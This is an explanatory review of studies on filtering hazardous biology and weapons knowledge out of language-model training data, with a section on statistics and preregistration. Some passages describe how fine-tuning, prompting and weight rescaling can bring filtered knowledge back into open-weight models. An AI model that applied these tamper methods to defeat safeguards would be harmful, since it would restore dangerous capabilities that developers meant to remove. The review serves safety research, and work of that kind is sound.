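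In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argued that the open-book weakness mattered less than it seemed, since a person with a search tool could find the same material without the model. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind, writing that the paper may have been too rosy about filtering and should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. In summer 2025 he had been thinking of chatbots, which offered little to someone who could already search. A year later AI agents were helping him a great deal with programming, even though he already knew how to program.

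O'Brien had revised his estimate of uplift, which none of the tests in *Deep Ignorance* measured. The paper's measurements had not changed, and it had reported the open-book result from the start. O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

### Anthropic's experiment on the same scale

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models in each pair were trained on the same number of examples. With the filter they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some filtering thresholds and losses at others.

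The team compared six ways of classifying documents. The best, a large model working from written instructions, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, slightly ahead of the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. But the filter that required a document to fail both classifiers slightly raised the WMDP score. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents they used to rank the classifiers. A classifier's test score is therefore weak evidence of what a model will learn from the filtered data.

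A fall of 2.9 points looks tiny beside the 12.9 points that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed. Anthropic's unfiltered model, however, had only 8.7 points above chance to lose. Dividing by that amount puts both studies on one scale:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy in per cent, and 25 is the score from guessing. Chen and colleagues report their own result this way, and the same calculation works for *Deep Ignorance*:

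| Experiment | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 52.8 | 39.9 | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 52.8 | 41.2 | 11.6 | 42% |

The laboratories' results look much closer on this scale, but the comparison is imprecise because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. If each model's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a rough estimate from Madaan and colleagues' models, the standard error would be about 14 points for Anthropic's share and 4 for the strong filter's. The 13-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error, so these figures don't establish that either filter was better.

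The formula also counts all accuracy above 25% as knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, more than either filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*, so some of this apparent knowledge may be test-taking. On the cloze version of the questions, the strong filter's share is 105% instead of 46%.

The two experiments also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues filtered and tested only biology, while Chen and colleagues targeted four kinds of weapon and do not say which WMDP questions they used. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and they give their filter's threshold but not how much of the data it removed. The comparison still supports the conclusion that two teams with different data and filters each removed a substantial part of the measured knowledge, and that neither removed all of it when the model could see the answer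 options.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the filtered model could relearn the filtered material, and left that question to future work. Their experiment therefore supports only a partial claim about the model's behaviour, since the filtered model still scored nearly 6 points above chance. Only *Deep Ignorance* provided evidence in August 2025 that the effects of filtering withstand fine-tuning at this scale.

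### OpenAI's negative result

O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's findings in 2025 but added that both teams' results were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He gave no reference, but he was probably referring to a short comparison by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of the risks of releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss.

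OpenAI filtered hazardous content, especially in biology, from gpt-oss's pretraining data and also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. It didn't make the same cut for its closed model o4-mini. The two models were about equally good at general science and mathematics, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained it to stop refusing, as they had done with gpt-oss, and found that the two scored about the same. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". A more reassuring possibility they saw was that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology.

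This is weak evidence against filtering. The two models were not otherwise identical, and any other difference in their training could have hidden an effect. More importantly, halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If a hundred documents explain the same fact, a model can probably still learn it from fifty. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, by comparison, caught about 98% of the target documents in their test set. OpenAI's result suggests that a mild reduction may have no measurable effect, which is compatible with the results from the other two laboratories.

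### Distillation and token-level filtering

Lee and colleagues reached a similar result to *Deep Ignorance* using distillation rather than a filter alone. They trained new "student" models to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model that had been through unlearning. Because a student starts from random weights, it can copy the teacher's outputs without inheriting the knowledge still in the teacher's weights. The students were small, and the relearning tests ran for up to 500 steps, a twentieth of the longest run in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment supports the idea behind filtering, that knowledge is hard to recover from weights that never held it.

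A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is on the target subject. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, published in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, partly because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous abilities. A small classifier identified the medical tokens. In one version, the model still read those tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaced them.

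At equal cost to biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, removing tokens took out more medicine than removing documents. To express the effect in compute, they asked how much an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

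For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure is uncertain because it appears to rely on extending the trend below the smallest model trained. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this design, so the trained models span only about an 870-fold range of compute. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, which also indicates a large effect.

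Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model filtered by documents needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with RMU. A model with tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, or nearly nine times as many as the document-filtered model.

A second team has since trained its own models on the same subject and the same public collection of web pages. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared both kinds of filter with RMU and with a new method that actively suppresses medicine during pretraining. Unlike Rathi and Radford, they applied RMU to a model that had already been filtered. The table gives the medical text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed to match the unfiltered one:

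| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter + RMU | Document filter + suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

These results confirm that token filtering resists longer than document filtering, and that its advantage tends to grow with model size. But the advantage for the largest model is 2.2 times, much smaller than Rathi and Radford's figure. Their largest model was nearly twice the size and the filters differed, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but the smaller one is a reason not to quote theirs as a general rule.

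The document filter's own results are more troubling, because 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel, undid its effect at the largest model size. That is roughly 0.0005% of the pretraining data, a hundredth of the share that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, without the facts needed to answer questions correctly. Their unfiltered models were also small and knew less medicine, which made them easier to match. Even so, a developer who promises resistance to a certain number of tokens has to specify the measure, because the number can change by orders of magnitude depending on which one is used.

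Suppression during pretraining did best by far on this measure, with a result about 20 times the document filter's for the largest model. On medical question tests, however, its lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs. The averages cover three repeats of the fine-tuning, not the pretraining, and all the results come from the method's inventors.

Filtering has also failed a relearning test in models trained on protein sequences instead of human text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training reversed the effects of filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk of misuse, so anyone who wants to check the result has to rebuild the models from public sequences.

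### Why filtering toxic text turned out differently

Maini and colleagues found that filtering toxic text can make a model easier to attack, and so did Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that made WMDP. Both teams had taught their models to refuse harmful requests, and both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two models built by another team, Maini and colleagues, which is unusual in this field. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, and one was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both through prompts, activations and fine-tuning, and had GPT-4o grade the replies to 250 harmful requests. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was also substantially more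 vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit Breaking protected the models well, so filtering's weak results weren't due to the models being impossible to defend.

This supports the second half of O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, that filtering removes precise knowledge but not dispositions such as a willingness to comply. It can't show that the kind of content explains the difference in results, because these models were also a quarter of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, had been trained to follow instructions, and were tested on compliance instead of accuracy. A decisive experiment would use the same dataset, model size and kind of fine-tuning throughout, and would filter a subject out of one copy of the data and a disposition out of another.

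The medical studies support the first half, since two more teams reduced a model's knowledge by filtering out data on a different subject. But Rathi and Radford also found that the filtering method affected how well their models learned to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained on document-filtered data learned this badly and refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. This resembles what Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had proposed for toxicity. The model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused other requests.

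Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. After token filtering, medical terms are among the words it hasn't trained on. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model that has never seen them used abusively can't identify it this way. By the same reasoning, a filtered model should struggle to tell one missing subject from another, and theirs did struggle to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

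The open-book test suggests that filtering affects knowledge and dispositions differently because they differ in how much information an attacker has to supply. A disposition takes little information to describe, so a handful of examples in a prompt can convey one, but not thousands of facts about virology. When the prompt does contain the fact in question, filtering fails for knowledge too. None of these experiments varied the amount of information directly, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

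### Outside tests of the *Deep Ignorance* models

No other team seems to have published a from-scratch rerun of *Deep Ignorance*. The studies of medicine are conceptual replications. The released weights have had at least one serious outside test, in Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Rosati had worked with three members of the *Deep Ignorance* team, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, on Che and colleagues' study of unlearning.

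Their argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Take a toy model whose output is the product of two weights, $f = uv$. With $u = v = 1$ the output is 1, and with $u = 4$ and $v = \tfrac14$ it is also 1. Now train both for one small step of size $\eta$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The output changes by about

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, g\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

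The bracket equals 2 for the first pair of weights and about 16 for the second. The two models produce the same outputs and contain the same information, but one learns eight times as fast. So a measure of how much information the weights hold can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. Even a perfect filter, which leaves the weights independent of the deleted documents, doesn't guarantee it.

Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered twin. They rescaled some of the weights without changing what either model outputs, and then trained on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times each. The accuracies, in per cent with standard deviations, were:

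| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Strong filter | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered twin, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |

The first two rows independently confirm the original finding over a short budget. Without rescaling, the filtered model ended almost 15 points behind its twin on held-out questions, a gap more than five times its standard error. It scored only about as well as a model that always chooses the longest answer.

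Rosati and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the filtered model caught up with its twin on the questions used in training. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account. But a model can memorise the questions it trains on, and on held-out questions the rescaled model was still 6 points behind. With three runs each, the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so it is unclear whether any advantage remains. The reversal in the last row is even weaker evidence, because the difference between 42.7% and 45.3% could easily be due to chance.

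The main comparison also rescales only the filtered model to make it learn faster. The unfiltered twin might learn faster after rescaling too, and an attacker would choose the fastest version of whichever model they had. The test shows that the original fine-tuning runs were not the strongest possible, which O'Brien and colleagues had said was likely. It doesn't show what happens over 10,000 steps, or when the training text is papers instead of exam questions. The weights of both models are public, so another team could rescale both and run the longer test without pretraining anything.

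## Analysis choices and preregistration

The choice of test questions determines which of the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance* appears to have removed more knowledge. The strong filter left a lower score than the weak filter on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions (39.91% against 41.16%), but a higher one on the 868 questions that remain after dropping those that models can answer from the options alone (34.68% against 33.87%). A researcher could defend using either set. This problem is called forking paths, where a study involves many defensible analysis choices, any of which could have changed the reported result.

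### How one honest analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that such choices can undermine a result even when the researchers ran only one analysis. Their examples come from psychology, but the argument applies to any field that uses significance tests:

1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It is therefore a statement about other data that the researchers could have obtained.
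2. To calculate it correctly, one has to know what they would have done with those other data.
3. A scientific hypothesis rarely dictates a single calculation. "Filtering removes dangerous knowledge" fits a fall on all the questions, on the hardest ones, or in one answer format only.
4. Researchers who have seen the data settle these details in light of them. Each choice can follow sensibly from theory, though with other data a different choice would have seemed just as sensible.
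5. Every path they might have taken gives chance another way to produce a significant result. The real risk of a false positive is therefore higher than the nominal 5%.

Gelman and Loken use $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the analysis choices and $T$ for the test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$. One who "fishes" runs many tests and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$. Gelman and Loken think most researchers compute a single test, $T(y;\phi(y))$, but make choices that depend on the data.

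If a researcher ran six independent analyses of pure noise, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. A researcher who runs only one of the six, but uses the data to choose which, has a risk of a false positive between 5% and 26%, depending on how closely the choice follows the results.

This argument applies even when researchers run only one test and never consider running another. Gelman and Loken compare two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in 2013. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each team could cite earlier research to support its choice, and each found a significant effect.

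Gelman and Loken find it implausible that a researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, and ask why a researcher who claims this did not register the plan. They are more sympathetic to the argument that a paper should report what its authors found, expected or not. But anyone who takes that position has to give up the usual meaning of the p-value.

The argument is weaker when effects are large and measurements precise, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge. Analysis choices are unlikely to produce a 12-point fall on WMDP, but they could easily produce a difference of a point or two between filters, or a finding that filtering did no harm.

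### Where a removal study forks

Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, sees little difference between the two kinds of choice. In a filtering study, the data processing is the experiment itself, so the paths begin to fork before anyone trains a model:

| Choice | Options in published studies |
|---|---|
| Filter | Keyword list; list plus classifier; classifier alone; classifier plus a list of hazardous names |
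| Threshold | 0.0105 or 0.5 for one classifier, 0.939 for another |
| Benchmark subset | All 1,273 biology questions; the 868 without shortcuts; the 1,076 that suit a cloze test |
| Answer format | Most probable letter; most probable answer text; written reply |
| Relearning budget | 16, 1,000 or 10,000 steps |
| Stopping point | A fixed number of tokens; a target score |

With three options for each of the six choices, there would be $3^6 = 729$ versions of the study.

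*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that the risk of searching for a good result depends on the number of defensible choices and the cost of trying another one. A new filter, threshold or stopping point requires another pretraining run, which few teams can afford. Scoring a finished model on another set of questions costs almost nothing. At full scale, an undisclosed search is therefore much more likely in the evaluation than in the training, although teams can also search for a filter cheaply using small pilot models.

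The choice of when to stop training can unintentionally exaggerate an effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained until the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they chose an annealing mixture partly to raise that score. They needed a score well above chance, but a model may pass a threshold partly by luck, and the comparison then starts from a score that is slightly too high. This hardly matters for a gap of 12 points but could matter for a gap of 3.

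### Choosing a filter by the score it is meant to lower

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared three filters: a fine-tuned classifier alone, that classifier plus a second one that had to agree, and the first classifier plus a list of hazardous names. They judged each filter at several thresholds by how far WMDP accuracy fell and how well the model retained ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. The classifier alone did at least as well as the others, so they chose it. The reported fall of 2.9 points comes from that filter at a threshold of 0.939.

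Chen and colleagues published the curves for the other thresholds and filters, so readers can see that they made a selection. But they used WMDP both to choose the filter and to measure its effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect. If five thresholds work equally well and chance moves each filtered model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points below the true value on average, or 40% of the reported fall. They do not explain why they chose the 0.939 threshold, so the actual bias may be much smaller, or zero.

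Chen and colleagues' account of the filter that failed also illustrates the fourth step of Gelman and Loken's argument. If the combination had succeeded, they could have credited the second classifier, which had ranked first on model-written test documents. It slightly raised the WMDP score instead, and they could attribute this to the difference between those documents and real web pages. Either explanation would have been reasonable, and the result determined which one they needed. The slight rise may also have been due to chance.

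Gelman and Loken recommend repeating an exploratory result under a fixed plan before publishing it. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who had found a large, significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. The team repeated the study with a new sample, big enough to give a 99% chance of confirming an effect of that size, and got a p-value of 0.59. A filtering study could do the same by choosing the filter and threshold on small models, then training a new pair of models at full size and estimating the effect from that pair alone.

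### Shortcuts, subsets and sampling error

WMDP scores partly reflect skills other than knowledge of biology. The longest option is right 46% of the time, probably because people who write exams add detail to make the right answer strictly correct. O'Brien and colleagues found the 405 questions with shortcuts using three models, which scored 55%, 51% and 50% when shown only the options. Three independent random guessers would all have been right on only about 20 questions. One of the models reportedly had a training cutoff before WMDP's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

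Removing those 405 questions leaves the 868 in the shortcut-free subset. To see whether either filter is really better, one can compare each gap with its standard error. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Questions | Strong filter, % | Weak filter, % | Gap, points | Standard error, points |
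|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 39.91 | 41.16 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 868 without shortcuts | 34.68 | 33.87 | −0.81 | 2.3 |
| 405 with shortcuts | 49.14 | 56.79 | 7.65 | 3.5 |
| 1,076 in cloze format | 24.44 | 26.77 | 2.33 | 1.9 |

The gaps on all the questions and on the shortcut-free subset are both smaller than one standard error, so chance alone could explain the reversal between them. Because the two models answered the same questions, the true standard errors are somewhat smaller. If their results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would be about 1.4 and 1.6, still larger than the gaps. Each filter also had only one training run, and the formula doesn't account for variation between runs.

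The only gap of more than two standard errors is on the shortcut questions, the set least suited to measuring knowledge, and even that gap is doubtful. The strongly filtered model's scores on the full set and on the other 868 questions imply a score of 51.1% on the 405 shortcut questions, not the reported 49.1%, which would shrink the gap to 1.6 standard errors. O'Brien and colleagues also report two scores for this model on the 868 questions, 34.68% and 35.37%, and three for its unfiltered twin, from 42.97% to 43.55%. Scoring by letter involves no random draw, so the evaluation set-up probably differed slightly between tables. They conclude that every combination of filters has strengths and do not name a best one.

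Dropping the shortcut questions is not obviously right either. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by more than 20 points, compared with 8.5 points on the rest. A model that just picked the longest option would not have lost so much. Recognising which of four statements sounds true takes some knowledge of biology, which the filter may have removed. These questions probably measure a mixture of knowledge and exam technique, so a researcher could reasonably report the strong filter's effect as 12.9 points with them included or 8.5 points without them.

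For all of these subsets, the filter and the test both come from the WMDP papers, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of dangerous subjects those papers missed. The benchmark's makers have not published which paper each question came from, so nobody can rebuild the filter with the test's source papers left out. In relearning tests, the shared origin puts the developer at a disadvantage, because training on text from the same collection is likely to prepare a model unusually well for the test.

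### Reporting every defensible analysis

Researchers can report a specification curve instead of defending a single analysis. They list the reasonable options for each analysis choice, run every combination and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether the conclusion holds across the curve or depends on a few combinations.

The published scores from *Deep Ignorance* allow a small comparison across analysis choices. O'Brien and colleagues tested four combinations of filters on the shortcut-free subset and the cloze version, and two of those combinations on all the questions. Accuracy was between 6.2 and 12.9 points lower than the unfiltered twin's in all ten comparisons. The conclusion that filtering lowers the score therefore holds on every version of the test, but the ranking of the filters changes between versions. The ten estimates are not independent evidence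 because they all use the same unfiltered model as the baseline.

Gringras (2026) applied the method to a larger safety evaluation in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study tested whether models score differently on safety benchmarks inside a scaffold, which is software that combines several calls to a model into one answer. It covered six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses. One scaffold split each question into parts and merged the answers, which lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points. The drop was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers.

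For another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, the main analysis found a small but significant decrease in safety, of 0.8 points. Across a broader set of 384 versions of the analysis, however, 74.2% showed a significant increase. A paper with only one of these analyses could have confidently reported either a decrease or an increase, depending on which one it used. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of having a model judge them, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four out of five exploratory findings.

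Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number when they estimate a quantity. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other. Someone could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

A specification curve includes only the analysis options the researchers thought of, and it counts poor options as much as good ones. Because the analyses share data, the percentage of significant results is not the probability that the finding is true. If every option uses WMDP, the curve also can't reveal that WMDP omits a subject.

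### Testing for "no loss of general ability"

Developers who claim to have removed an ability from a model usually also claim that the model kept its other abilities. Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their harmless benchmarks. A non-significant result can mean that nothing changed, or that the experiment was too small to detect the change.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no loss. The researcher first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test must then reject two possibilities, that the true difference is below $-\Delta$ and that it is above $+\Delta$. The result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

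Gringras registered a margin of 2 points. The scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools lowered safety by 0.8 points (interval −1.19 to −0.30), which was statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard. In a separate comparison of answer formats, the difference on a test of factual recall was 1.0 point and not significant, but its 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so it would be useless as evidence of no change.

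The same test can be roughly applied to *Deep Ignorance*. The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.10 points and the strong filter by 1.71. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each difference a standard error of about 0.6 points. Adding the run-to-run spread of 0.57 points that Madaan and colleagues measured raises this to about 1.0. The 90% intervals are then:

- weak filter: −1.7 to +1.5, which passes with a margin of 2 points
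- strong filter: −3.4 to −0.1, which fails

Madaan and colleagues measured that spread on models that scored at chance, however. If it is really 1 point for models that know more, the weak filter's interval widens to between −2.6 and +2.4, and it fails as well. With one run per filter, the data can't settle the matter. If filtering truly costs nothing and the spread between runs is $s$, the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

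$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If the spread between runs is 1 point, showing that a filter does no harm takes about five runs with a margin of 2 points and about 17 with a margin of 1 point. This can be more runs than it takes to show that the filter works.

Averaging across the benchmark can also hide a loss. If a model lost 20 points on one of 57 equally large topics, its overall score would fall by less than half a point. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored school and college biology separately from the 53 topics unrelated to biology. An overly broad filter is most likely to do damage in general biology, so general biology needs its own margin.

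### Preregistration and its record

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, measures and analysis plan before seeing the results. The data can then no longer influence the analysis choices, which turns $\phi(y)$ back into $\phi$. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find, which removes the incentive to withhold a disappointing result.

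Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. The hypotheses themselves may explain part of the difference, because many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose this format for claims they already doubt. But psychologists' ordinary predictions are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selection and flexible analysis probably account for much of the gap.

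A paper by Protzko and colleagues (2023) seemed to offer further support for preregistration. It reported that four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods had produced 16 new findings that replicated at a high rate. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted it in 2024, partly because it claimed preregistration for analyses that had none and because the authors, several of them prominent advocates of preregistration, had chosen outcome measures with knowledge of the data. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration works, though it doesn't show that the practice fails. It also shows that a claim of preregistration means little until someone compares the paper with the plan.

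Gringras makes that comparison easy by listing nine departures from the plan, four of which were later reversed. The others include running 18 and 384 specifications instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000, a configuration error that halved the output limit for scaffolded models, and the addition of a sixth model to the original five. A more serious problem was that the registered questions on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, turned out to be factual questions about AI systems. Gringras kept them as a control and registered replacements in a published addendum, so there is a record of the correction.

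Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance, and that registering an analysis of familiar public data would be close to meaningless. The second point applies to released models, because anyone can score the *Deep Ignorance* models privately and then register the result as a prediction. A plan for new training runs is more credible, because the results do not yet exist. For public data, Gelman and Loken would rather researchers analysed all the relevant comparisons together.

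### Proposals for machine learning

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI conferences and journals to require preregistration, which they say none currently requires. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration had made their projects longer and more stressful but on the whole still recommended it.

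Vaccaro offers a template for preregistering experiments on AI agents. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for discarding answers and the model that does the grading. They would also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried before choosing one. This disclosure is meant to deter researchers from trying many versions and registering only the one that worked. Researchers could still conceal this, but they would have to make a false statement in the registration.

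Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that preregistration matters more for cheap experiments, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. Publishing the code is not a substitute, since it lets others rerun the final version but doesn't show how many versions came before it. The objection hardly applies to pretraining, where a single run costs tens of thousands of dollars, but evaluation is as cheap as Horton and colleagues describe.

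### Testers who have to adapt

A tester who attacks a safeguard can't write down the method in advance. The tester has to adapt a good attack to what the defence does, and a developer who knows the list of attacks can prepare for them. The tamper-resistance method TAR withstood most of its developers' 28 attacks but failed against another team's variations of them.

The solution is to preregister the budget, the measure and the failure threshold, but not the method. A recovery claim covers every method within its budget, so replicators can fairly try many methods, and one success is enough to refute the claim. Changing the budget, the questions or the threshold after seeing the scores would be unfair.

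Chance can still mislead the tester. Suppose a model's true accuracy after each of 50 different attacks is 37%, and the registered threshold is 40%. On 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 50 scores would be about 3 points too high on average, enough to reach the threshold even though no attack had raised the true accuracy to 40%. The plan should therefore require the tester to repeat the best attack and score it on questions not used in the search.

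Vaccaro's template allows a similar compromise in staged studies, where the next step depends on early results. Researchers write the decision rule in advance. For example, they might state that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. A tester could also register that a second team will take over if the first finds nothing within half the budget.

### A sample registration

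The following page is for an invented filtering study at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter lowers accuracy on the main test by at least 5 points, without a meaningful loss of general ability. |
| Work so far | The team tried three filters and four thresholds on 1-billion-parameter models and attaches all the results. No full-size model exists yet. |
| Filter | The attached code and keyword list, with a classifier threshold of 0.0105. |
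| Training runs | Five filtered and five unfiltered models of 6.9 billion parameters, with the listed seeds. If a run fails, the team uses the next seed and reports both. |
| Stopping point | 550 billion tokens for every model. Only the final weights count. |
| Main test | 1,000 new questions in cloze format. The writers have not seen the filter and work from papers that played no part in building it. |
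| Main analysis | Difference between the two groups' average scores, with the training run as the unit. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval shows a fall of at least 5 points. |
| General ability | MMLU without biology, with a margin of 2 points, and general biology, with a margin of 5. Each passes if its 90% interval lies within the margin. |
| Relearning | An outside team may use any method, with up to 20 attempts of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens each. Resistance fails if the best attempt, repeated and scored on 500 unused questions, brings a filtered model within 5 points of the unfiltered average. |
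| Other results | WMDP biology scores on all the questions, the shortcut-free subset and the cloze version, whatever they show. Any further analysis carries the label "exploratory". |
| Changes | A public log with the date of and reason for each change. |

Each arm has five runs because the general-ability test probably could not establish a 2-point margin with fewer. Training the ten models would cost about half a million dollars. A team that can afford only one model per arm could still preregister everything else on the page, but would have to present the main result as a single-run estimate and drop the claim about general ability.

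## Several teams testing one claim

A preregistered plan keeps researchers from adjusting their analysis to the results, but the outcome may still depend on who carries out the plan. Testing the same claim with several teams can show whether it does. Psychologists have done this on a large scale, using three designs that would each test something different about a removal claim.

### Three designs from psychology

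*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 completed replications of studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. Nearly every study had a single new team, which chose one key result, sent its protocol to the original authors for review and registered it publicly. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The replications' effects were, on average, half as large as the original effects.

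Small samples can't explain the drop, because the replications had, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If all 97 positive findings had been accurate, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The success rate depends on the measure, though. The replicating teams judged 39% of the effects to have replicated, and combining the old and new data gave a significant result for 68%, on the generous assumption that the original results were unbiased.

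A similar project could list every filtering or unlearning paper from one year's main conferences, choose in advance the key number to re-test in each, and assign each paper to an outside team. This would estimate how far to trust a typical removal claim. Existing re-tests can't do that, because outsiders picked prominent methods to attack. The project would need many papers, since 7 successes out of 20 would leave a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 57% for the true success rate. Some papers would also go unclaimed. Psychologists left 41 eligible articles unclaimed, often because the studies needed resources few teams had, such as macaques or brain scanners. Filtering studies would probably go unclaimed too, because they need new pretraining runs.

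The Many Labs projects gave many laboratories the same protocol. The first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten effects replicated consistently. *Many Labs 2* tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 125 samples, running each protocol in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Results mostly varied little between sites, and only one of the effects near zero overall varied significantly. Failed findings therefore seldom worked well in some places and badly in others.

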